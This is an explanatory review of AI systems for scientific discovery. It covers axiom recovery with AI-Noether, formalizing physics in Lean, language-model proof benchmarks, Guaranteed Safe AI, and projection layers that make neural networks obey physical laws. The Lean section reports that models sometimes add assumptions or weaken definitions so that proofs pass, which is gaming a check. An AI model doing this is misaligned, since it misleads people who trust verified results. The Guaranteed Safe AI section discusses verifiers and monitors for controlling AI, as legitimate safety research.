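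The test may have been easier than it looks. The constant 0.1319 applies to periods in thousands of days, but the published table of binary stars gives years, and Cory-Wright and colleagues do not mention a conversion. Without a conversion, the formula would be wrong by a large factor whatever the masses were. They also knew what cap to set because they knew that exactly one of the six axioms was false. For other cases, they suggest trying several caps and comparing the resulting laws.

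### Finding a missing axiom

In both experiments, the correct axioms were already in the list. If one is missing, AI-Hilbert can compensate with more data but does not identify the missing axiom. Cornelio and colleagues suggested abduction for this problem, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to AI-Hilbert, automates this step. Making the unexplained law itself an axiom would always work, so the aim is to add as little new information as possible.

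They explain the idea with two axioms and a law:

x² = ay² and z = by imply b²x² = az²

Suppose we know the axiom x² = ay² and have found the law from measurements of x, z, a and b. Nobody has measured y, so no fit to the data can produce the missing axiom z = by. But we can multiply the known axiom by b² and subtract it from the law, which gives

a · (z − by) · (z + by) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The solutions therefore fall into three groups, with a = 0, z = by or z = −by, and the missing axiom is one of these equations.

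AI-Noether does the same for larger theories. It combines the known axioms with the law and splits their joint solution set into pieces that cannot be split further, each described by several equations. This step, called primary decomposition, is like factoring a polynomial, but for a system of equations. AI-Noether then adds each piece's equations to the known axioms one at a time, eliminates the variables that do not occur in the law, and keeps the equations that make the law derivable.

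Srivastava and colleagues tried this on Kepler's third law without the axiom for gravitational force. The decomposition produced four pieces. In three of them, both forces and some of the masses or distances were zero. From the remaining piece, the system selected one equation, F_g · (d1 + d2)² = G · m1 · m2, which is the missing axiom.

Other deletions leave more than one candidate. With the axiom w · p = 1 removed, which links the frequency w to the period p, the system returned w · p = 1, F_g · p² = m2 · d2 and w · p = −1. The second equation combines the same information as the missing axiom with the known axioms. The third makes either the period or the frequency negative, so a person would discard it.

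### Explaining a law does not make an axiom true

In the small example, six different pairs of equations imply b²x² = az². One can take either x² = ay² or b = 0, and combine it with z = by, z = −by or a = 0. Each pair is minimal, meaning that the law no longer follows if we remove either equation. (Two of the pairs amount to the same theory, because b = 0 turns both z = by and z = −by into z = 0.)

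All six explain the law equally well, but they can give different values of y. For example, a = 4, b = 1, x = 6 and z = 3 satisfy the law. Together with x² = ay², the axiom z = by makes y equal to 3, while z = −by makes it −3. No further measurements of x, z, a and b can determine which axiom is right. Knowing what the symbols stand for may help. Srivastava and colleagues note that a = 0 is not an interesting condition if a is the mass of a pendulum, but it might be if a is a temperature in Celsius.

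The same reasoning can also explain a false law. Suppose we delete the gravity axiom again but supply the exoplanet formula in the form G · m1 · p² = d³, with the period scaled so that w · p = 1. The other axioms then lead to

F_g = G · m1² · m2 / ((m1 + m2) · d²)

This "law of gravity" implies the formula exactly, and it nearly matches Newton's law when the planet is much lighter than its star. But swapping the labels of the two bodies would change the force. AI-Noether uses no data, so it cannot detect that the formula it is explaining is wrong.

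### How often AI-Noether succeeds

Srivastava and colleagues deleted axioms from known theories and checked whether the system could make the law derivable again.

| Theory | Single axioms recovered | Pairs and triples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | 4 of 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Flow in a pipe (Hagen–Poiseuille) | 4 of 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Time dilation | 5 of 5 | 8 of 20 |
| Neutrino decay | 5 of 5 | 7 of 20 |
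| Escape velocity | 5 of 5 | 6 of 20 |
| Light damping | 5 of 5 | 5 of 20 |
| Compton scattering | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| Hall effect | 7 of 9 | not tested |

It recovered 45 of 47 single axioms, in about four seconds each on average. The two it failed to recover came from the theory of the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a current in a magnetic field. These axioms define the volume of the conductor and the number of charges in it.

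With two or three axioms missing, the system succeeded in 37 out of 100 cases overall, and its success rate for each theory was between 25% and 60%. It did much worse with three axioms missing than with two. For time dilation, it succeeded with six of the ten pairs but only two of the ten triples.

A success is also less informative when several axioms are missing. For Kepler's law, the system returned F_g · p² = m2 · d2 when the axioms F_g = F_c and w · p = 1 were missing, and returned the same equation when the formula for centrifugal force was missing as well. The equation makes the law derivable, but it merges the missing axioms into one and does not show how to separate them. Srivastava and colleagues explain that recovering several axioms usually requires several laws that depend on them.

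They also tested a theory with a false axiom and no correct replacement in the list. They started from the time-dilation axioms, with N2 instead of R2, and supplied Einstein's formula as the law to explain. They report that the equations had no common solution, and that removing the axioms one at a time produced solutions only when N2 was removed. The system then proposed c · T = 2L, which is R2, along with equivalent equations and versions with the wrong sign.

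The equations in the paper do not support the claim that only N2 can be at fault. A clock at rest satisfies all of them, including N2. For a moving clock they conflict, but removing R1 resolves the conflict too. The values c = 1, v = 0.6, T = 1, f = 1, d = 0.5, T0 = 0.8, f0 = 1.25 and L = 0.583 satisfy Einstein's formula and every listed axiom except R1. So the algebra shows that an axiom is wrong, but not which one. Physicists blame N2 because of other evidence about light.

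### Testing with invented theories

There are few real theories to test such systems on, which is why Srivastava and colleagues wrote SynPAT, the generator of random theories from the previous section. Its equations have term lengths and powers about as common as in Feynman's lectures. One of its theories contains these two axioms, in which W is an amount of work and x1′ and x2′ are speeds:

W · d2 · x1′ = G · m2 · p and d2² · sin θ · x1′ = d1² · x2′

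Eliminating x1′ gives the law to be found, x2′ = G · m2 · p · d2 · sin θ/(W · d1²).

SynPAT also produces false theories by replacing one axiom with a random one. The new axiom must have matching units, must not contradict the others, and must change the solutions. For Kepler's law, one of the replacements was

F_g · m1 = d1 · m1² · w² + d1 · m2² · w²

The correct equation has only the term with m1². For Jupiter and the sun, the extra term changes the force by about one part in a million, so observations of the planets might not reveal the mistake. For two stars of equal mass, the extra term makes the orbital period about 41% too long.

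Some of the false theories are less realistic. Another replacement was F_g + 2d1 · m1 · w² = d2 · m2 · w². Combined with the centre-of-mass axiom, it makes the gravitational force negative, while the gravity axiom makes it positive for any positive masses, so no orbit can satisfy both. SynPAT accepts the theory because its test for contradictions allows negative and complex numbers.

The full collection has 216 theories, each with five false versions. For the 36 theories compared earlier, Srivastava and colleagues also ran AI-Hilbert with one axiom replaced, so that the axioms could no longer prove the law. The table shows how many of the 36 laws AI-Hilbert found, with PySR for comparison.

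| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Hilbert, correct axioms | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| AI-Hilbert, one false axiom | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| PySR, no axioms | 15 | 9 | 1 |

One false axiom cut the number of successes by more than half at both noise levels and by nearly half without noise. At 10% noise, the success rate fell from 22% to 8%. (The paper's text gives the starting figure as 47%, but that is the result for 0.1% noise.) With good data, AI-Hilbert with a false axiom did slightly worse than PySR with no theory. With 10% noise it did slightly better, perhaps because the remaining true axioms still helped, but a difference of two laws is too small to tell.

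A smaller test used variants of the theories behind Kepler's law and time dilation. On noiseless data, AI-Hilbert found seven of ten laws when given correct axioms and four when given a false axiom. PySR found five. These results agree with the larger test, though ten cases are very few.

AI-Hilbert had a harder task with SynPAT's false theories than in the experiments of Cory-Wright and colleagues, who included the correct axiom alongside the false one, so the program only had to choose between them. SynPAT's false theories lack the correct axiom, so after dropping the false one, AI-Hilbert has to infer the missing information from the data.

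Srivastava and colleagues say no current system can identify the false axiom and propose a better one from data, and the collection also includes data for this task. AI-Noether's repair of the clock theory is similar, but it started from Einstein's exact formula, which AI-Descartes had not been able to find in the measurements.

### Do accepted laws suppress discoveries?

A system that rejects every formula in conflict with accepted laws may reject a discovery. For example, a physicist who had the atomic-clock data but had never heard of relativity might enforce the Newtonian axioms as a hard constraint. The only formula that would pass is f = f0. The slowing of the clock would then look like an unexplained error of a few parts in 10¹⁵, which is easy to blame on the instrument.

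Srivastava and colleagues also warn in their SynPAT paper that a background theory may bias a search away from a good formula. Their results with one false axiom suggest that this happens. They list cases where current theories disagree with observations, including the rotation of galaxies and the amount of lithium from the early universe. The standard account of the Big Bang predicts about three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. A program that enforced every axiom in that account could not find a formula that matched the observations.

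If a set of laws is inconsistent, Cory-Wright and colleagues' method can produce a formal proof of the inconsistency, which they suggest using to reconcile the laws. Such a proof is more useful than a poor fit because it lists the assumptions that cannot all be true. In the clock example, these would be R1, N2, R3, R4, R5 and the formula fitted to the data, so the physicist would know that at least one of the six has to change.

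This answer works only if the method reveals conflicts between the axioms and the data. AI-Descartes does, because it fits formulas to the data before checking them against the axioms. AI-Hilbert does if the theory is given a low enough weight that the fitted law can depart from it to match the data. If a model cannot violate the law, the only sign of a conflict is error that remains however much data the model is given.

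Measurement error makes a proof of conflict harder to interpret. At 0.55 metres per second, the measured slowing of the clock was about ten times what Einstein's formula gives. Taken as exact, that measurement would refute relativity as well. The measurements at higher speeds follow the formula much more closely, so noise is the better explanation. A useful test therefore has to check whether the theory and the data disagree by more than the measurement error, which someone has to estimate.

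The objection is therefore strongest against hard constraints used alone, and fitting a second model without the disputed law is a simple precaution. If that model predicts new measurements clearly better, the law or its use in this setting should be re-examined. This check works only if the instruments are precise enough. Clocks accurate to only one part in 10¹³ could not have detected the effect at 36 metres per second, and both models would have fit the measurements.

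## Where do machine-readable laws come from, and do they say what scientists mean?

A program can test a formula against a theory only if the theory's axioms are machine-readable. For the real theories in the last three sections, people wrote those axioms by hand. Cornelio and colleagues did so for only five of their 81 Feynman formulas. Bobbin and colleagues describe it as a limit of AI-Descartes that a human expert had to express each theory in formal language. The practice is older than AI-Descartes. According to King, the robot scientist Adam, which planned and ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s, stored its background biology as logical statements. But researchers encoded only what each project needed, and few physical theories exist in a form that other projects can reuse.

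### Lean and Physlib

Researchers now do much of this work in Lean, the proof-checking language that Bobbin and colleagues used for Langmuir's derivation. KeYmaera X, the prover in AI-Descartes, searches for a proof itself, whereas in Lean a person or an AI system supplies the proof and a small program called the kernel checks it. The kernel Bobbin and colleagues used had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for experts to inspect. Lean can also express infinite sums and derivatives, which many physical theories need.

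Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained 289,120 theorems in September 2026, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026). Physlib, which Tooby-Smith started, is meant to be a similar library for physics. It is much smaller than Mathlib and covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum information, quantum field theory and string theory.

Contributors to Physlib choose a starting point, such as a model or an equation, and prove what follows from it, rather than deriving all of physics from one set of axioms. If the starting assumptions hold, so does the conclusion. Someone can later derive the starting point from a deeper theory without invalidating the earlier theorems.

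### A proof about kinetic energy

Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the method with a particle moving along a line. Their definition of a particle has three parts:

- mass, a real number
- velocity, a real number
- mass_pos, a proof that the mass is greater than zero

Creating a particle in this system requires all three, so every particle comes with the assumption that its mass is positive. They then define kinetic energy as E = ½ · m · v² and state the theorem that E ≥ 0 for every particle.

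The proof replaces E with its definition, retrieves the proof that m > 0, and calls a built-in routine that works out the sign of a product. The factor ½ and the mass are positive, and the square of a real number is never negative, so the product is never negative. Without mass_pos the theorem would be false, since a mass of −2 and a velocity of 3 would give an energy of −9.

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions about such a result:

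- Does the proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement express the intended physics?
- Do the assumptions fit the system being studied?

Lean checks only the proof. If someone forgets the ½ and defines kinetic energy as m · v², Lean will still accept the theorem, because m · v² is also never negative, even though this "kinetic energy" is twice the real one. Even the correct definition is inaccurate for fast particles. At 80% of the speed of light, it gives 0.32mc², while relativity gives 0.67mc². The proof doesn't limit the speed, so users have to know where the theorem applies.

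How an assumption enters Lean also affects how much damage a contradiction can do. Positive mass is a condition in the definition of a particle, so theorems that use the definition apply only to objects with positive mass. Lean's axiom command instead makes a statement available everywhere without proof. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage using it for physical assumptions, because two incompatible axioms would make every later theorem worthless, as the previous section explained. A contradictory definition does less damage. If it required the mass to be both positive and negative, one could prove anything about such particles but never construct one, and the rest of the library would be unaffected.

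### Adsorption theory in Lean

Translating a theory into Lean often exposes assumptions that scientists leave unstated. Bobbin and colleagues in Tyler Josephson's group also formalized the BET theory of adsorption in layers. The area covered by layer i is proportional to xⁱ, where x is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas turns to liquid. The total amount of gas is a sum over infinitely many layers, which is finite only if x is less than 1. The 1938 derivation did not state this condition. When x is greater than 1, the final formula still produces a number, but it is meaningless. For example, the formula gives a negative amount of gas when x is 2 and the theory's energy constant has a typical value of 100.

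In another step of the 1938 paper, Brunauer, Emmett and Teller argued that one of their constants is the reciprocal of the pressure at which the gas turns to liquid. Bobbin and colleagues could not reproduce this argument in Lean. They instead proved that the predicted amount of gas goes to infinity at that pressure, and added the claim about the constant as a premise.

Lean's conventions can also change what a definition means. If a function has no derivative at some point, Lean sets the derivative there to zero. Bobbin and colleagues first tried to define a constant function as one whose derivative is zero, which is correct on paper for smooth functions. In Lean, however, a velocity that jumps from 0 to 10 metres per second at a single instant would also count as constant, because its derivative is zero before and after the jump and Lean sets it to zero at the jump. They fixed the problem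 by requiring the motion to be smooth.

Proving that a theory's logic is sound does not make the theory true. When one of the researchers described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the reply was "but BET isn't accurate." Bobbin and colleagues agree that the theory often departs from measurements, and say that they verified only its logic.

Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *LeanBET*, also from Josephson's group, connected the BET derivation to a working program. Laboratories use BET theory to estimate the surface area of porous materials. Let n be the amount of gas on the surface at relative pressure p, n_m the amount that would fill one layer, and C the energy constant. The BET formula can be rearranged to

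p / (n · (1 − p)) = ((C − 1)/(n_m · C)) · p + 1/(n_m · C)

Plotting the left-hand side against p should therefore give a straight line. Its slope and intercept add up to 1/n_m, where n_m is the amount in one layer, from which the area can be calculated. But real data follow the line over only part of the pressure range, and analysts have to choose which part. When 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements, the areas they calculated for some materials differed by more than a factor of five.

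An existing Python program, BETSI, removes the choice by fitting a line to every run of consecutive data points and applying fixed criteria to select one. Ugwuanyi and colleagues rewrote it in Lean and proved that the program considers every possible run, that each fitted line minimises the squared error, and that the selected result meets the criteria. They also proved that the straight-line formula follows from the layer theory. On 18 of 19 sets of measurements, their program matched BETSI to machine precision. On the other, the areas differed by 0.03%, and they could not find out why.

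One gap between the proofs and the running program is that the proofs concern real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In floating-point arithmetic, for instance, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly greater than 0.3, so a comparison very close to a threshold could be wrong. Ugwuanyi and colleagues consider this unimportant here because measurement errors are far larger than rounding errors.

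The other gap caused a disagreement with BETSI. To estimate values between data points, the program's first version joined the points with straight lines, while BETSI uses smooth curves. As a result, the two sometimes selected different data points and reported different areas. Only the comparison with BETSI revealed this. The theorems did not specify how to interpolate, so both methods satisfy all of them and no proof could have settled which to use.

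### A theorem that failed in Lean

Formalization can also show that a published result is wrong. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found such an error in a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis and colleagues. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particle physics. The model makes physical sense only if its potential energy V has a lower limit, since otherwise the fields could keep releasing energy forever.

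V can be written as

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

where K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative arrangement. Maniatis and colleagues claimed that V has a lower limit exactly when every k satisfies one of two conditions: either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

For any single k this is correct. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually outweighs the other, and V has a minimum. But the minimum can be lower for some k than for others, and there may be no limit to how low it gets. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the 2006 test, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0. Now take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small angle θ. Choosing K to make V as small as possible gives

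V = −sin²θ / (4(1 − cos θ)²)

This is about −100 at θ = 0.1 radians and −10,000 at θ = 0.01, and it has no limit as θ approaches zero. V is zero at θ = 0, so testing only that arrangement would reveal nothing.

The mistake is in the order of "for all" and "there is", which also mattered for the unknown constants in Langmuir's law. Each k has its own lower limit, but stability requires one limit that works for every k. Tooby-Smith's corrected condition, proved in Lean, requires a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0 and, if J₂ < 0, J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄.

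Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work, because the error affects only borderline cases and many physicists consider only the K² term. The way the error was found is more worrying, because Tooby-Smith chose the paper as a routine exercise, expecting it to be correct, and it was among the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize. Still, one case cannot show how common such errors are.

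### How well AI systems write formal physics

Writing a theory in Lean used to take too long for most physicists, and AI systems are changing that. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) tested eight language models on 200 physics problems from textbooks and competitions. People had already translated the problems into Lean, so the models only had to supply the proofs. A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts passed Lean's check.

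| Model | Without the library | With the library | With the library, 34 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

The library here is a small collection of units and physical theorems that Li and colleagues wrote for the test. They call it PhysLib, but it is separate from Physlib. It helped the large general-purpose models far more than the two provers in the table, which are specialised for mathematics. The general-purpose models solved none of the hardest problems, which depend most on the new library.

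These problems test less physics than their name suggests. In one, a car's position is given as both at²/2 + v₀t and 3t² − 2t, and the model has to prove that the acceleration a is 6 and the initial speed v₀ is −2. The model only needs to compare coefficients, because a person has already supplied the physics as a premise, in the formula for position.

Those results are out of date. By October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues were describing general-purpose models as very good at writing proofs. Other work supports this. Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In physics, Douglas and colleagues used AI coding assistants to formalize the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles do not interact, and to prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. In that project, experts chose the definitions and the overall strategy.

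AI systems are weaker at choosing definitions because, as the kinetic-energy example showed, a wrong definition usually produces no error. A failed proof produces an error message, so a model can try again until the proof passes. Krippendorf and colleagues report that models sometimes define a special case instead of the general concept, or add assumptions that make the proof easier. Another common fault is to name a theorem after a physical law when the theorem is true only because the definition already contains the law. For example, someone could define force as mass times acceleration and then "prove" Newton's second law in one step.

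People can test a definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it. For kinetic energy, one such fact is that an object of constant mass gains kinetic energy at a rate equal to force times velocity. The correct definition passes this test, but the version without the ½ fails because it gives twice that rate. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend many such tests, covering known special cases, symmetries and limits. AI systems are good at producing these tests, but a person still has to decide which facts ought to hold.

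Review by people is becoming harder, though. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, too long for anyone to realistically read. This matters little when a theorem's statement is short and familiar, because readers can check the statement and let Lean check the proof. But with a new physical theory that has hundreds of definitions, they would also have to check every definition the statement depends on.

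### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using the same pattern to control AI systems that act in the world. Testing can find harmful behaviour but cannot rule it out, so they want a proof, or at least a proven limit on the probability of harm. Their design has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
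- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

The world model plays the role that the background theory played in earlier sections, and the specification is the statement to be proved. A proof therefore leaves open, as before, whether the specification captures what people mean by safety and whether the world model fits the world.

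Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Neural-network simulators that nobody can interpret rank near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a formal proof that they follow from the basic laws of physics rank higher still. Even a perfect account of the laws would not be enough, because some facts have to be observed. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on the state of human cells, which cannot be deduced from physics. Specifications similarly range from simple rules, such as avoiding collisions, to a complete account of what people want. "Harm" is hard to define formally, partly because people disagree about borderline cases.

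The main criticism is that the world model will not be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof would also need detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its software but not about the physical process of landing on Mars. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong.

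*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be correct without being exact. For instance, it could predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough if the system is safe at every temperature below 50. The same method can handle people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model includes a range of possible actions, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with measurements while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they disagree.

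This reply answers the demand for complete rules and exact data, but ranges that are too wide can make a true statement impossible to prove, as in interval arithmetic. For example, a world model that allows for every possible human action may make it impossible to prove that any useful system is safe. The claim that the temperature stays below 50 still needs evidence from measurements, and a monitor helps only if it measures the right quantity and reacts in time to prevent damage.

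Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has approved is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, which someone has to justify with data. They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

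The largest test of the idea so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. In November 2025, the programme stopped investing in specialised AI that would use its verification tools and concentrated on the tools themselves. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists cybersecurity as the main application, alongside work on medicine supply chains.

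This approach is easier to apply to software than to the physical world, because the rules a program runs under are written down in full, and software is also where the clearest progress has come. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof assumes that the processor works as specified, so it would not cover a defective transistor, which is one of the failures Dickson lists for the lander.

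## How can a neural network be built to obey a law exactly?

A theorem prover can test a fitted formula against a law because the formula is short. A neural network may contain millions of fitted numbers, so its designers usually apply the law while building the network, either by penalising violations during training or by adding a final step that corrects each output.

### Penalties on the residual

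A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and returns a value u, such as the temperature there. Software can differentiate the network, so we can put u and its derivatives into the governing equation and calculate the residual. Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give the usual quantity that training minimises:

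loss = average of (u(xᵢ, tᵢ) − uᵢ)² over the data + average of residual² over the collocation points

Collocation points are places where training checks the equation without needing measurements. For one-dimensional problems, Baez and colleagues used 100 data points and 10,000 collocation points.

Like any soft constraint, this penalty can leave violations between the collocation points and even at them. Take a pipe that carries 10 litres a minute and splits into two outlets, whose flows must add up to 10. Suppose the meters read slightly high, so the data show 6.4 and 4.2. If we fit the outlet flows y₁ and y₂ by minimising

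(y₁ − 6.4)² + (y₂ − 4.2)² + ω · (y₁ + y₂ − 10)²

then their sum exceeds 10 by 0.6/(1 + 2ω). The excess is 0.2 for ω = 1 and 0.003 for ω = 100, and no finite weight brings it to zero.

Large weights can also make predictions worse. Baez and colleagues added a penalty for changes in a conserved total and tried several weights:

| Weight of the penalty | Relative error of the solution | Error in the conserved total |
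|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.22 |

A penalty does not always reduce the violation. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a simulated distillation column that separates two refrigerants. The average violation of four linear laws on test data was 0.011 with a penalty and 0.007 without one.

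*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) points out that some optimisation problems have no solution once their constraints are softened into penalties. Suppose the aim is to make y as large as possible while keeping it at or below 1. If the penalty is 0.5 for each unit above 1, each further unit of y adds 1 to the objective and subtracts only 0.5, so y grows without limit.

### Why training with a penalty can fail

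Krishnapriyan and colleagues described a more basic problem in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021). Networks that solved easy cases of standard convection, reaction and diffusion equations failed on slightly harder ones. The networks were large enough to represent the solutions, but the penalty made the loss very hard to minimise.

One reason is that derivatives magnify rapid variation. Suppose the network's error is a · sin(x) + b · sin(10x), and the equation contains a second derivative. Differentiating twice multiplies the second term by 100, so the average squared residual is proportional to a² + 10,000b². Training has to take steps small enough not to overshoot b, and steps that small barely change a. Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025) describe another problem in *DAE-HardNet*. In the equation ∂²v/∂x² + ∂²v/∂y² = 0, any constant v has zero residual,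 so training can lower the penalty by flattening the solution instead of finding the right one.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues cut the error up to 100-fold by starting with an easy version of the equation and gradually making it harder, or by having the network predict one stretch of time after another. Golder and colleagues note that these remedies leave the constraint soft. Many researchers have since turned to hard constraints, which may also make training easier. Baez and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in different directions. A projection layer cut the largest curvature about 100-fold for an equation describing shallow-water waves, but it made the loss slightly harder to minimise for a simpler equation.

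### Projection onto a linear law

Some networks obey a law because of their structure, such as those that derive forces from an energy (covered in a later section). A projection layer is more general because it can be added to the end of almost any network. Suppose the law is Ay = b, where y lists the outputs and A and b may depend on the inputs. The network makes a raw prediction ŷ, and the layer replaces it with the nearest y that satisfies the law.

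To find this point, minimise ½‖y − ŷ‖² subject to Ay = b. Lagrange's method gives

y = ŷ − Aᵀλ

for some list of numbers λ, one per law. Substituting this into Ay = b gives AAᵀλ = Aŷ − b. Solving for λ and putting it back produces

y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b)

The inverse exists as long as no row of A is a combination of the others. (Iftakher and colleagues derive the same formula, but their expanded version has the wrong sign in the term for the inputs.)

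For the pipe, A is the row (1, 1), b is 10 and AAᵀ is 2. The raw prediction (6.4, 4.2) has a residual of 0.6, so the layer subtracts 0.3 from each outlet and returns (6.1, 3.9). The penalised fit approaches the same point as ω grows, but the layer reaches it in one step, with only rounding error left.

We could instead have the network predict the flow at one outlet and calculate the other. Keeping the first prediction gives (6.4, 3.6), while keeping the second gives (5.8, 4.2). Projection avoids this choice, but its result depends on the units. If we express the second flow in millilitres, projection applies nearly the whole correction to the first outlet, and the result is again (5.8, 4.2) in litres.

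### When the correction reduces the error

Projection never increases the total error if the truth satisfies the constraints and the allowed outputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let z be the truth, and let y be the point of the set nearest to ŷ. If the product (ŷ − y) · (z − y) were positive, a short step from y towards z would stay in the set and come closer to ŷ. That is impossible because y is already the nearest point. The product is therefore zero or negative, and

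‖ŷ − z‖² = ‖ŷ − y‖² + ‖y − z‖² − 2(ŷ − y) · (z − y) ≥ ‖ŷ − y‖² + ‖y − z‖²

So the error falls whenever the layer changes the prediction. If the true flows are (6.4, 3.6), correcting the raw prediction from (6.4, 4.2) to (6.1, 3.9) reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.42. But the correction also makes the prediction for the first outlet, which was exactly right, 0.3 too low.

The guarantee no longer holds if the law is wrong. Suppose the pipe has an unmodelled leak, and the true flows are (6.0, 3.8). A raw prediction of (6.0, 3.9) has an error of 0.10. The layer changes it to (6.05, 3.95) to make the sum 10, which increases the error to 0.16.

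Iftakher and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test. They generated data from y = x² for x between 1 and 2, then required y ≤ x, which is false throughout that range. The best prediction this rule allows is y = x, with a mean squared error of about 1.03. Their constrained network had an error of 0.99 on its test sample, compared with 0.028 for an unconstrained network.

The inequality above compares a single prediction before and after correction, so it does not guarantee that a network trained with the layer will be more accurate than one trained without it. In another of Iftakher and colleagues' tests, two feeds, A and B, mix in a pool that supplies two products, and a third feed is added to each product. Given the flows of A, B and the products, the network predicts the pool's sulphur content m and four other flows, subject to mass balances and sulphur limits. The constrained network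 reduced the average violation from 551 to 0.00001, but its mean squared error was higher, at 92 compared with 68 without constraints.

The inputs determine m, because the mass and sulphur balances together give m = (3A + B)/(A + B). The remaining laws are therefore linear, even though they multiply m by flows, and the allowed outputs form a convex set. If the data obey the laws, exact projection of the unconstrained network's predictions could not have raised its error above 68, so the extra error must come from training with the layer or from inexact projection.

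Grontas and colleagues nevertheless recommend training with the layer in place, because adding it after training can give worse results. They train their networks to minimise an objective function rather than to get close to known answers.

### Conserved totals

Baez and colleagues applied projection to solutions of partial differential equations. Let u₁, …, u_n be the network's values at n evenly spaced points a distance Δx apart. If u is a density, the total mass is approximately Δx · (u₁ + … + u_n), and this must equal a known number c. The projection adds the same amount to every value:

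new uᵢ = uᵢ + c/(nΔx) − (average of u₁, …, u_n)

This is the pipe again, with n outlets. To preserve an energy-like total, Δx · (u₁² + … + u_n²) = c, the layer multiplies every value by

√( c / (Δx · (u₁² + … + u_n²)) )

(The formula printed in the paper omits Δx.)

The projection reduced the error in the conserved totals to between about 0.000001 and 0.0005. Its effect on the solution's accuracy varied. Fixing the total of u lowered the relative error from 0.162 to 0.008 for a shape carried along a line, but raised it from 0.016 to 0.080 in the two-dimensional version. Fixing the total of u² in the two-dimensional version raised the error to 0.225. The projected network had the most accurate solution in nine of the 15 comparisons in the results table, although the text gives the number as 11.

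The layer also needs the correct value of c at every time. Baez and colleagues calculated it from the reference solution, but in practice it would have to come from measurements or from the flows across the boundary.

### Inequalities

Suppose the outlet flows must also be non-negative, and the raw prediction is (10.8, −0.2). Projecting onto the line where the flows add up to 10 gives (10.5, −0.5). Raising the negative flow to zero gives (10.5, 0), which adds up to 10.5 instead of 10. If we keep alternating between these two steps, the points on the line are (10.25, −0.25), (10.125, −0.125) and so on, getting closer to (10, 0).

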